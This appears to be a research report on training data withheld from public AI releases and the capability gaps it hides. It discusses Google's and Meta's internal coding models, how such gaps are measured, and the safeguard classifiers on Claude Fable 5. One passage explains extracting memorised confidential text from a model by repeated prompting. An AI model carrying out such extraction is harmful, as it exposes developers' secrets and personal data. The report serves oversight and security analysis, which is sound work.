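# Training data withheld from public AI releases and the capability gaps it can hide

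## What separates an internal model from its public release

A public release is a model that outsiders can reach through a product, a programming interface or downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Large AI developers also run internal models, which only their staff or a few invited outsiders can use. Many of these are future products still in testing. Others were trained on material that the developer keeps out of everything it sells, above all its own source code. Such material is withheld data, meaning training data used for an internal model but not for the public release to which that model is compared.

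Regulators, forecasters and rival companies mostly see only public releases, so they can misjudge what a developer is able to do. The gap between internal and public models may be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic had disclosed one such model, "Model 2", in August 2026 and had no plan to release it, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withheld training data is only one of several possible causes of such a gap.

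### Which models count as internal

Writers on AI governance disagree about what "internal deployment" means. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it by access, as making a system available only to the developer's own organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define it by use. They include any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the developer, meaning work that shapes the developer's own AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. Under this definition, a model sold to the public also counts once the company's engineers use it to help train its successor.

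Charnock and colleagues have a good reason to count a model as internal even if the public can use it too. If the concern is how much autonomy a model has inside the company and who checks its work, it hardly matters whether outsiders can buy the same model. The researchers prefer to call models available only inside the company "unreleased models", and they acknowledge that these pose a separate problem because their capabilities are especially hard to assess from outside.

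Withheld data raises that separate problem, so this report uses the access definition from here on, extended slightly to include models that a few invited outsiders can also use. In practice, the two definitions mostly cover the same systems (Charnock and colleagues think an exclusive model is very likely to end up doing privileged work), but they differ in edge cases. For example, a helpdesk model that is trained on company manuals and answers staff questions about parental leave is internal by access but not by use.

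### How a model is made, and where extra data can enter

A language model learns by predicting text. The developer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text x of n tokens, the probability of the whole is

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and training adjusts the weights so that this number goes up for the texts in the training set. A model that has seen thousands of programs calling some in-house library will therefore give high probability to correct calls to that library. A model that has never seen the library has to guess.

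Most commercial developers do not publish their training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its own in full, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of every stage. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad material. Mid-training used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve the model's performance on code, mathematics and factual questions. The team then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model, to help it handle long documents. To make the model usable, post-training began with example answers, moved on to pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and earns a reward when its answer passes a check. The larger model took about 56 days to train from start to finish, including roughly a day and a half of mid-training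 and nine days of post-training.

Mid-training has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the first and more than the second. *OctoThinker* (2025) has a similar definition and tentatively traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. Here the term has a narrower meaning: training on new data that the developer adds towards the end of pretraining, before tuning the model for use.

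During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. The developer can then fork the model by training copies of the same checkpoint in different ways. From one base, Ettinger and colleagues made a model that reasons at length before answering, another that answers directly, and several more that went straight to reinforcement learning. A company can fork a model in the same way and train only one branch on its private data.

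Developers could add the extra data at any stage, but including it from the start of pretraining means paying for the most expensive stage twice, once for each model. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, ruled out training from scratch for this reason when they built Gemini for Google, the company's in-house coding model. They added internal data in mid-training and post-training instead. Internal and public models built this way share most of their training and can have the same size and architecture, so an outsider can't learn anything about the internal model's data from its size and architecture.

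A model can also use private documents without being trained on them. In retrieval, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input when it answers. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so any difference it causes does not come from withheld training data, although the two could look much alike from outside. Kini and colleagues call the results of retrieval mixed, and they did not compare it directly with their own method.

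### What developers hold back

Source code is the obvious example. Google's main repository holds billions of lines, much of it built on libraries that don't appear in public training sets. But a model can learn to program from the plentiful public code, so private code probably adds mainly familiarity with one company's libraries and habits.

Engineering logs are harder to replace, because they record how code was written and what it did when it ran. Kini and colleagues describe how Google's editing software saves a programmer's session as a series of snapshots. If the program fails to build at the second snapshot but builds correctly at the fifth, the edits in between are an example of a repair that no human has to label. The team extracted millions of training examples this way. Logs from running services add information such as which service calls which and where time is spent.

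Records of staff activity are a related kind of data. They show which tools an engineer opened, what she searched for and which documentation she read before changing anything. Public repositories mostly show the finished change, without these earlier steps, which are useful for training a model to carry out long tasks on its own.

Expert and customer data come from people rather than machines. At Google, employee volunteers checked examples for post-training, and software engineers supplied database queries with plain-English descriptions. Customers' conversations could also be used for training, but a company that stores them does not necessarily train on them. Anthropic, for example, keeps traffic from its most capable class of models for 30 days and has promised not to train on it.

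The last kind is hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous viruses. A company would leave this out of a public model because somebody might use the answers to do harm, whereas it guards its source code because the code is valuable.

### Measuring the gap

Take a set of tasks D, and let S_int(D) and S_pub(D) be the scores of the internal model and the public release on it. The capability gap is

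G(D) = S_int(D) − S_pub(D)

The gap between two models depends on the tasks used to measure it, and it can be negative. Gemini for Google scored 1.05 times as high as ordinary Gemini on a public test of fixing software bugs, but 0.84 times as high on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

Anthropic's Model 2 is another example. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, which he reckons at about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the model Anthropic was then offering to selected partners. The two scales are not comparable, so one can't say that the second gap is eight times the first. But someone who had seen only the index would have thought the model barely worth keeping back.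 (The choice of comparison matters as well. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, which shrinks the gap from 12.5 points to 8.)

A broad benchmark will tend to dilute an advantage that comes from narrow data. If an internal model outscores its public release by 40 points on one task in twenty and matches it on the rest, its average lead is 2 points. The tasks where the data helps most may also be ones that only the developer can set.

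### Four causes of a gap

The internal model may simply be newer or larger than the public one. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and during that time the gap was just the difference between one generation and the next.

An internal model may get more computing power per answer than its public release. Charnock and colleagues note that extra computation when answering can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what its training would suggest. Suppose a customer who asks a model once has a 5% chance of getting a correct answer to a certain kind of problem, and a program can reliably check the answers. A developer that runs 50 independent attempts with the same weights and keeps whichever passes the check succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

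An internal model may have fewer safeguards than its public release. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. The two are the same underlying model, but separate programs called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 and send risky ones, on hacking or biology for example, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such handover, and in those the two models performed effectively the same. On hacking tasks, however, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was in effect answering the requests.

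Or it may have different training data, as Gemini for Google does.

The effects of each cause generally can't be measured separately and added up, as the 50 attempts above show. Suppose the public model, which has never seen a company's code, solves a task on that code 0.1% of the time, and the internal model solves it 5% of the time. With a single attempt each, the data adds 4.9 percentage points. Giving the public model 50 attempts raises its score to about 4.9%, so the extra computation adds 4.8 points. Adding both gains to the starting score predicts just under 10% for an internal model with 50 attempts, but the true figure is 92%. Most of the gap comes from the two causes acting together, because extra attempts help far more when the data has made each one more likely to succeed.

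The numbers in that example are invented, but training experiments suggest the same conclusion. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled setup in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers could vary one training stage at a time. With total computation held fixed, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in the training data. So the benefit of private mid-training data may depend a good deal on what the developer does afterwards, and a test straight after mid-training could understate it.

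Safeguards also hide the other causes of the gap between an internal model and its public release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A score on those prompts partly measures a different model, and the testers could not see what, if anything, Fable 5 had learned about them from its own training data.

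### Why a data gap lasts

Outsiders can address three of the four causes. If the internal model just hasn't been released yet, they can wait. They can pay for more attempts per question, at least where the developer sells access. Safeguards are harder to address, but a developer can lift them for people it trusts, as Anthropic did for the partners who received Mythos 5. Outsiders have no similar remedy for withheld training data, short of access to the internal model.

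A delay gives the developer a temporary advantage, while withholding training data can give it a lasting one. If each public release is the internal model from L months earlier, every score the developer reaches internally is matched publicly L months later. The developer stays ahead, but each particular advantage expires. An advantage from withheld data doesn't expire this way, because each new public release is also trained without the data. Delaney and Acharya (2025) mention an example of each in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. OpenAI planned to hold back a model that had reached gold-medal level at the world's leading school mathematics competition for some months, after which the public would get its abilities. Google had Gemini for Google, which was for internal use only, so the public could not expect to get its abilities just by waiting.

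A lasting gap can still change in size. Public models improve, and a strong enough general model may work out an unfamiliar library from a few examples, which would shrink the gap on that library even if nobody released anything. Code also changes, so a model trained on last year's version gradually loses its advantage. A developer could also pass on part of the skill while keeping the data private, through distillation, which means training the public model on the internal model's outputs. But the developer can counter these effects by repeating the private training on every new base model with fresher data. Whether the gap shrinks overall is an empirical question, and the answer is likely to differ between a company's build system, where outside knowledge helps little, and general programming, where public models have plenty to learn from.

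## Which developers train internal models on data their public models lack

Google and Meta have confirmed that they train coding models on their internal code for their staff to use. Journalists have reported some details of Google's more recent plans. There is much less evidence about other large developers.

To show that a developer withholds data, we need evidence that it trained an internal model on the data and left the data out of the public release. Engineers often publish papers about the internal model because they built it. Companies have less reason to list what they did not use, so the omission often has to be inferred. Below, a claim is confirmed if the company or its named employees have made it publicly, reported if journalists attribute it to leaked documents or unnamed sources, and inferred if it follows from other facts but nobody in a position to know has stated it.

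### Google

The public record on Google starts with DIDACT, which trains models on the process of writing software as well as on the finished code. Maniatis and Tarlow (2023) explained in *Large sequence models for software development activities* that Google's programming tools had logged every operation on its code for decades. DIDACT turns these logs into training examples. Each example contains the state of a file, an intent (such as a reviewer's comment or a compiler error) and the action the engineer took in response, which the model learns to predict. The model writes its actions in a compact language, so it can rename a variable that appears in dozens of places with a single instruction.

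By then Google had given its engineers three tools built this way, including one that acts on reviewers' comments and one that repairs failed builds. Maniatis and Tarlow also gave the model an empty file and had it predict one edit after another until it had written a whole program. They thought the method might produce general programming skill as well as familiarity with Google's habits. If they were right, training on logs like these could widen the capability gap on ordinary programming too, but Maniatis and Tarlow published no benchmark scores that would test this.

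Goose came next, and is known from leaked internal documents. Langley (2024), in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'*, quoted their description of it as a "descendant of Gemini" trained on "25 years of engineering expertise at Google". According to the documents, Goose could answer questions about Google's technology and write code with its internal tools. Google also planned to make it the first general-purpose language model that staff could use for internal coding. Langley could not establish how well it worked, and Google did not respond to a request for comment.

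Within months, Google employees had confirmed the substance of this under their own names. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, wrote that the company was "doubling down" on combining its Gemini models with the DIDACT data. They added that Google tuned its code-completion models on logs of which AI suggestions its engineers accepted, rejected or corrected. Outsiders could not easily copy this data. A month later Nikolov and Taneja (2024), in *Accelerating code migrations with AI*, described a version of Gemini that Google had fine-tuned on internal code and data, following the DIDACT method. Neither post uses the name Goose, so it is only an inference that Goose was one of these models.

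Nikolov and Taneja's model helped with migrations, which are changes engineers have to make consistently across a large body of code. In the main example, Google's advertising business was running out of 32-bit ID numbers and needed to switch to 64-bit ones in tens of thousands of places. An engineer chose an ID and listed the files that probably needed changing, and the software added related files such as tests. The model then proposed edits. The software tried several differently worded prompts in parallel, compiled the results, ran the tests and had the model repair whatever failed. An engineer checked the remaining edits before sending them to reviewers. AI wrote 80% of the modifications in the changes Google accepted, and the engineers estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand.

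These figures show that the system was useful, but they don't measure a capability gap. Nikolov and Taneja did not run ordinary Gemini through the same process, and part of the success must be due to the repeated attempts and automatic tests, which would have helped any model. Kini and colleagues later tested Gemini for Google against ordinary Gemini. They list the same ID migration among the uses of Gemini for Google, which links the 2024 model to the current one. They also write that general-purpose models lack exposure to internal libraries and other material missing from public training sets. This nearly confirms that ordinary Gemini was not trained on Google's repository, but they were describing such models in general, not listing the training data of any particular model.

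According to several outlets' summaries of an April 2026 article in The Information, a technology news site, Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models, partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's were better. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run pretraining for Gemini, led the team. Citing The Information's sources, The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* adds that Google was relying more heavily on models trained on its internal code, which it could not release publicly.

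Neither The Decoder nor McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* says that the strike team was training the unreleasable models. The team's known task was to make models better at long programming jobs, such as writing new software from scratch. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) comes closer to linking the team to those models, since it presents coding models built for internal use as part of the same plan. It also quotes Google's statement to The Information, which mentions "tremendous adoption" of its internal tools but not what Google trained them on.

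Kini and colleagues' paper, which appeared the following month, is separate evidence that models trained on Google's code exist. The claims that reliance on these models is growing and that Google cannot release them still depend on The Information's sources. The Decoder and McNamee both add that the internal models could help Google build better public ones, in which case customers would get some of the benefit even though the data and the models stayed inside Google.

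### Meta

Meta provides the clearest early comparison because the public model came with a description of its training data. In 2023 Meta built CodeCompose, an assistant that suggests code as an engineer types. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta started from InCoder, a public model trained on 159 gigabytes of openly licensed code and 57 gigabytes of text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. InCoder had therefore not been trained on Meta's private repository.

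They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InCoder on a few billion lines of Meta's code. They used only files that staff had changed in the previous two years, so that the model would not learn from code that was no longer being edited. The training took four days on 128 graphics chips. For the test, they took 20,000 files the model had not seen, hid a stretch of code at the end of a line in each, and counted how often a model restored it exactly.

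| Language | Public InCoder | Trained on Meta's code, original format | Trained on Meta's code, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 23.1% | 35.5% | 48.8% |
| Hack | 14.2% | 37.8% | 57.7% |
| Flow (JavaScript) | 18.6% | 30.8% | 52.2% |
| C++ | 23.4% | 24.2% | 40.0% |

The internal model scored 1.4 to 4.1 times as high as the public one, but some of that gain probably didn't come from the data. For the last column, Murali and colleagues also changed how they presented the code during training. They hid text only after characters where the assistant would offer a suggestion, such as an opening bracket, and they gave the model the file's path and programming language. The middle column keeps InCoder's original format, so it better shows what the private code contributed. The score for Hack still rises 2.7 times in that column, while the score for C++ barely changes. They did not report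 a model trained in the new format on public code alone, so it's unclear how much the format would have added without Meta's data.

The differences between languages make sense given how much public code exists in each. Meta created Hack and uses it heavily, but little Hack code is public. Public C++ code is plentiful, and InCoder had presumably already learned most of what a model its size could from it. The ratios are not a reliable guide to current models, which are far larger and can read much more of the surrounding code before they answer. Murali and colleagues caution that the benefit of training on Meta's code may not hold at other companies.

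Meta soon changed the base model to CodeLlama, a coding model it had released publicly, and fine-tuned it on the company's own data, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024). *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) calls the internal version iCodeLlama and lists its training data: code from Meta's main repository, the comments in that code, and related documentation. A sister model, iDiffLlama, also trained on records of code changes so that it would learn how code evolves. This is a confirmed case of a company releasing a model, training it further on private data, and keeping the result internal, so outsiders can test CodeLlama but not iCodeLlama. Meta has since built more models for its own code reviews, and *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how they draft a fix when a reviewer comments on a change.

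In 2026 Meta also began installing software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to a Reuters report relayed by Roytburg (2026) in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the purpose to her, saying the company's models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

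More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against Meta's employee-tracking programme, the Model Capability Initiative, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta then let staff switch the tracking off for up to 30 minutes at a time during sensitive tasks. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that the company paused the whole programme on 22 June because the data had been visible across the company. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

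Meta has confirmed that it collected the data, but there is no evidence yet that it used the data to train internal models and not public ones. The spokesperson mentioned agents that help people with everyday computer tasks, which sounds like a product. If Meta trained its public models on the recordings, outsiders would never see the data but could still test the resulting capabilities.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers

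Anthropic's public explanation of its training data reveals little about whether its internal models are trained on data its public models lack. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four sources: public information on the internet, data licensed from other businesses, data from users and paid workers, and chats or coding sessions that customers have agreed to share. The list does not include the company's own source code, but it covers only sources that may contain personal data, so the omission is not evidence of whether Anthropic trains on that code.

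On the same page, Anthropic does disclose that it may use conversations it flags for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the company's usage rules. It lists this use separately from training on chats that customers agree to share to improve Claude. If it keeps the two uses separate, some flagged conversations would train the Safeguards models but not the public ones. This is an inference, and the Safeguards models may only detect misuse.

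Model 2, Anthropic's unreleased model, leads on the test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic may have trained it on those researchers' code and notes, but a newer or larger model could show the same pattern without any private data, so the scores alone can't support that claim.

The closest evidence for OpenAI is a press report mentioned by Roytburg. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through a data company called Handshake AI, to upload real documents and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. This data is private, but it comes from outside OpenAI, and the report does not connect it to a model that only OpenAI's staff can use. The only mention of Microsoft is Langley's passing note that it had rolled out its Copilot assistant to internal teams, which does not show whether the assistant had any special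 training.

None of the works cited in this section says whether OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI or Amazon trains internal models on its own code. All four are therefore graded "no evidence", which is weaker than a finding that they have disclosed nothing. Their system cards (documents published alongside a model that describe its training and testing) may address the question. All four have plenty of private code, and Meta's four days on 128 chips suggest that they could have afforded to try it on a small model. The practice is therefore plausible at these companies, but not established.

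*Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes an in-house coding model with 92 billion parameters that serves more than 100,000 of its developer's own engineers. The company updates the model in scheduled rounds of post-training. Between rounds, research teams fine-tune an existing checkpoint on candidate datasets to see whether the new data improves the intended skill without damaging others. The company could easily add fresh private data to each round. But a model can serve that many engineers without being trained on their code, so its size and number of users alone do not make it a case of withheld data.

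### Why such models stay inside

The summaries of The Information's article differ on why Google can't release the models it trains on its own code. The Decoder cites how different Google's code is from the public code normally used to train coding models. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* cites the trade secrets the models contain. McNamee gives no reason.

heise's explanation is the more convincing. Unusual training data might make a model less useful to customers, but it would not prevent Google from selling it, and Gemini for Google did slightly better than ordinary Gemini on a public test of fixing bugs. Trade secrets would be a real obstacle. Even so, this is a second-hand report of what unnamed people told a journalist, and Google's published statement gives no reason at all.

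A model can give away secrets because training raises the probability of the text it has seen. If the same passage turns up in many files, the model may learn it almost by heart, which researchers call memorisation. Someone who supplies the beginning of the passage can then get the model to continue it. Suppose the next 40 tokens are confidential and the model gives each correct token a probability of p, provided that it has got the earlier ones right. The chance of recovering all 40 in one attempt is

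p⁴⁰

If p is 0.5, the chance of extracting the passage in one attempt is about one in a trillion, so the passage is safe in practice. If p is 0.9, the chance is about 1.5%, and a patient attacker would expect to succeed once in 68 attempts. If p is 0.99, the chance is 67%. Security researchers have recovered hundreds of verbatim passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just by querying it.

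A developer can reduce the risk by removing repeated passages before training, or by blocking answers that match its own files. Neither would stop a model from describing how an internal system works in new words, or from using the right internal names. One Meta engineer told Murali and colleagues that CodeCompose had filled in a global variable whose name and location the engineer had forgotten. The tool is meant to do this inside Meta, but in a public release the same answer would give outsiders details of Meta's code that an attacker might find useful when looking for weaknesses. Blocking also works only while the developer runs the model. Meta released CodeLlama for download, and if it did the same with iCodeLlama, users could remove the filter.

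Licences may be another obstacle, though this is entirely inferred. A large company's repository usually includes code from other firms, which it may be allowed to use but not to pass on. It may also include code under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on that code to share the source. Purely internal use normally avoids that requirement. Whether releasing a model that can recite the code counts as distributing it is legally contested, so a cautious lawyer would advise against releasing one.

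Personal data raises a similar problem, because engineering logs record what particular people did. Kini and colleagues used anonymised logs for part of their post-training, and Meta's employees worried that the tracking software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. No developer cited here has given personal data as its reason for keeping a model internal. Doing so would do little to prevent the kind of leak that halted Meta's programme, which exposed people's data to their colleagues.

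The closest a developer comes to confirming any of these reasons is a remark about research methods. Kini and colleagues explain that they did not test open-weight models partly because of "strict data governance protocols regarding the ingestion of internal code". In other words, Google limits which models may learn from its code even when the work stays inside the company. It would probably be at least as strict about releasing a model trained on that code, but this is an inference, since the remark concerns only what goes into a model.

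## How Google trained Gemini on its own code, and what it gained

Gemini for Google is the best-documented internal model trained on withheld data. In May 2026, Kini and colleagues, who built it, published a paper describing its data and training and comparing its performance with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding public release. The internal model led by about 5% or less on most fixed benchmarks, including Google's own, but by much more on some measures in a trial with 29,000 Google developers.

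### What the dataset contains

The team assembled about a trillion tokens of training data, roughly ten times what the Allen Institute used to mid-train Olmo 3. Kini and colleagues sort their data into six categories. The percentages below come from their illustrative sample mixture, so the real proportions may differ.

| Category | Contents | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Code by Google's developers, prepared for code completion | 25% |
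| Activity timelines | Tools opened, searches made and documents read during a task | 23% |
| Issues and fixes | Broken builds, failed tests, bugs and style violations, with their repairs | 22% |
| Change generation | Code before and after review, with descriptions and reviewers' comments | 20% |
| Knowledge | Technical documentation, design documents, questions and answers between staff | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Traces of running services, and edits that made code more efficient | 5% |

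Only a quarter of the sample is ordinary source code. Almost two-thirds records how engineers changed code or what else they did while working on it, and few companies have such records. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google tool that corrects code after an engineer pastes it. The researchers trained it on logs of individual edits and warn that other companies may not record their engineers' typing in such detail.

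Nguyen and colleagues threw out logs more than four months old so that the tool would not suggest obsolete libraries. They also removed third-party licensed code and code whose origin they could not establish.

The team chose the data proportions for Gemini for Google by training smaller models on different mixtures and comparing their scores. It then trained two full-size models on the best mixture. One builds on Gemini Flash and is fast enough to complete code as an engineer types. The other builds on Gemini Pro and handles harder work, such as restructuring existing code.

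### How a review comment or a repair becomes a training example

A model trained on plain text learns to continue it. Google wanted a model that could change existing code on request, so the team rewrote many of its records as instructions, each followed by the edit that carried it out.

Suppose an engineer proposes some new code, and a reviewer comments that one line makes a needless copy of a large object. The engineer rewrites the line and the reviewer approves. Google's systems keep the code before the comment, the comment itself and the code afterwards:

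(C_initial, comment, C_final)

Comparing the two versions of the code gives the edit, written Δ, which lists the lines the engineer removed and added. Training then raises the probability of this edit, with the reviewer's comment as the instruction:

P(Δ | Code_original, Instruction)

Kini and colleagues count only the model's predictions of the edit, not of the old code or the comment. If δ₁, …, δₘ are the tokens of the edit, training reduces the loss

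−Σₖ log P(δₖ | Code_original, Instruction, δ₁, …, δₖ₋₁)

This matters because the original file may be hundreds of lines long, while the edit may change only one line. If the loss covered the whole example, it would mostly train the model to reproduce unchanged code.

Repairs to broken builds have the same form, with an error message in place of the reviewer's comment. (A build turns source code into a program that can run.) The repair, Δ(tᵢ, tⱼ), is the difference between the snapshot at time tᵢ, when the build failed, and a later one at time tⱼ, when the error was gone. Johnston and Tang (2024), in *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, explain that Google also keeps a log of every build, which supplies the error message. The model learns

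P(Δ | Code_broken, Error_signal)

The build data has more reliable labels than the review data. A successful build proves that the error is gone, although the engineer may have removed it by deleting something useful. Review comments have no such check. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a discussion and fixing the problem are different outcomes, so some of Google's review examples probably contain edits that did not address the comment. Nguyen and colleagues roughly measured this kind of noise for Smart Paste by checking about 200 training examples by hand, and found just over 80% plausible. They compensated for the noise by collecting more than seven million examples.

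Code completion needs a different format. The team cuts a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, then puts the middle last so that the model learns to predict it from the other two. The model needs this skill when an engineer is adding a line halfway down a file, because the new line must fit the code below it as well as the code above.

### Adding the data without losing other skills

Training on new data can make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The new training adjusts the same weights that hold the old skills, and nothing in the new data corrects the model when those skills decline. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* measures forgetting as

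F = L(θ_after) − L(θ_before)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L is its loss on the original pretraining data.

Google ran into this problem at its first attempt. The team took the finished pretraining checkpoint of Gemini and simply continued training on internal data. The result did well at changing existing Google code, but its general coding skills collapsed. Kini and colleagues then changed the method and recovered most of the loss, as these percentages of tasks solved at the first try show:

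| Model | Data science | Code from a plain-English request | Competitive coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Gemini for Google, continued pretraining | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini for Google, mid-training | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The new method recovered 80% of the lost points in data science, 89% in writing code from a request and 70% in competitive coding. It combined two changes, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

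One change was replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining data into the new data. If an old skill starts to fade, the model does worse on the replayed examples and training corrects it. Kini and colleagues do not give the proportion they used. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mixture with 20% replay kept every group of general benchmarks within 1.2 points of its starting score over 65 billion tokens, and 40% brought no clear benefit. Google's dataset was about 15 times as large, which may be why its model still lost four to seven points on each test.

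Replay also protects only the skills that the replayed data exercises. *Replay on Demand* (2026) proposes a method that adds old data whenever the model's loss on it rises, but acknowledges that the method can't detect forgetting of anything the available data doesn't cover.

The other change was to start from an earlier checkpoint, taken "before the final convergence phase" of Gemini's pretraining. Kini and colleagues do not explain why this helps, but a likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining so that the model converges. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* notes that a model needs a higher rate to learn new data, but that too high a rate damages general skills even with replay. Introducing the private data before the model converges may avoid a disruptive jump in the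 rate.

Other teams have had similar trouble. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, trained six small coding models on private code from Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. The models' average score on HumanEval, a public test of writing short programs, fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. *Thomson* (2026) describes a team that tried several ways of restraining the training and found that each one weakened the new skills about as much as it protected the old ones. The team recovered the lost abilities by merging the model's weights from before and after training.

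Google's method may also have gotten less out of the data than it could have. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares adding specialist data late with including it from the start of pretraining, and finds that including it from the start works better no matter how much replay the late training uses. If the same is true of Gemini, a developer willing to pay for a second full pretraining run could get a larger capability gap from the same private data.

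### Expert routing

Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, so parts of it consist of many subnetworks called experts. A component called the router sends each token to a few of them. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model, but it works badly if the router sends most tokens to the same experts, because those become overloaded and the others get little training.

Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form:

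L_aux = n · Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. If eight experts share the work equally, the penalty is 8 × 8 × (1/8 × 1/8) = 1. If one expert gets everything, the penalty is 8. The developer multiplies the penalty by a weight before adding it, and too large a weight can harm the model by preventing the experts from specialising.

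The standard methods failed on Google's data. Kini and colleagues saw the model's test scores stop improving about 45% of the way through training. The internal data was so uniform that the router strongly favoured certain experts, and the model dropped many tokens. The team customised the routing to fix this but published no details.

A sudden change of data can cause similar trouble. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that an abrupt switch to mid-training data produced a sharp spike in the balancing penalty, and that a gradual switch avoided it. A gradual switch might have helped Google at the start of the run, but it would not have made the data less uniform, and the scores did not stall until much later.

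### Post-training

The team then post-trained the model on Gemini's usual examples and some internal ones. Some of the internal examples were engineers' requests to change code, with a record of whether the engineers accepted, rejected or rewrote the result. Others were prompts from code migrations, and questions and answers from internal chatbots. Gemini for Google therefore differs from Gemini in two stages of training, and Kini and colleagues do not measure each stage's effect separately.

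Adding more of a developer's private data to training doesn't always improve a model. To improve the model's reasoning, the team generated a plausible series of steps leading from the request to the finished edit for many past changes, such as searches, files opened and reasoning, and added these to the training before post-training. After post-training, the model was worse at calling software tools, apparently because it had picked up a wordy style that clashed with the exact syntax the tools need. The team also tried storing data in its own formats, but had to return to Gemini's because the new formats caused problems in post-training.

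### Results on fixed benchmarks

Kini and colleagues report each score as a ratio to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so a value above 1 means the internal model did better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs in public software | 1.05 |
| Aider Polyglot, whole file | Coding exercises, answered by rewriting the file | 1.04 |
| Aider Polyglot, edit block | Coding exercises, answered with search-and-replace blocks | 1.13 |
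| Aider Polyglot, unified diff | Coding exercises, answered with a list of changed lines | 0.94 |
| Aider Polyglot, multiturn | Edit blocks over several turns | 1.01 |
| LiveCodeBench, execution | Broader coding skills | 1.01 |
| LiveCodeBench, unit test | Broader coding skills | 0.97 |
| Google SWE Tasks | Internal software tasks | 1.05 |
| Google Code Transformations | Internal changes to existing code | 1.04 |
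| Hidden Math, hard subset | Mathematics | 0.99 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 0.84 |
| IMO AnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 0.94 |
| ARC AGI | Abstract puzzles | 1.04 |
| GradQA | Graduate-level reasoning | 1.03 |
| MMMU-Pro | Reasoning about text and images | 0.96 |

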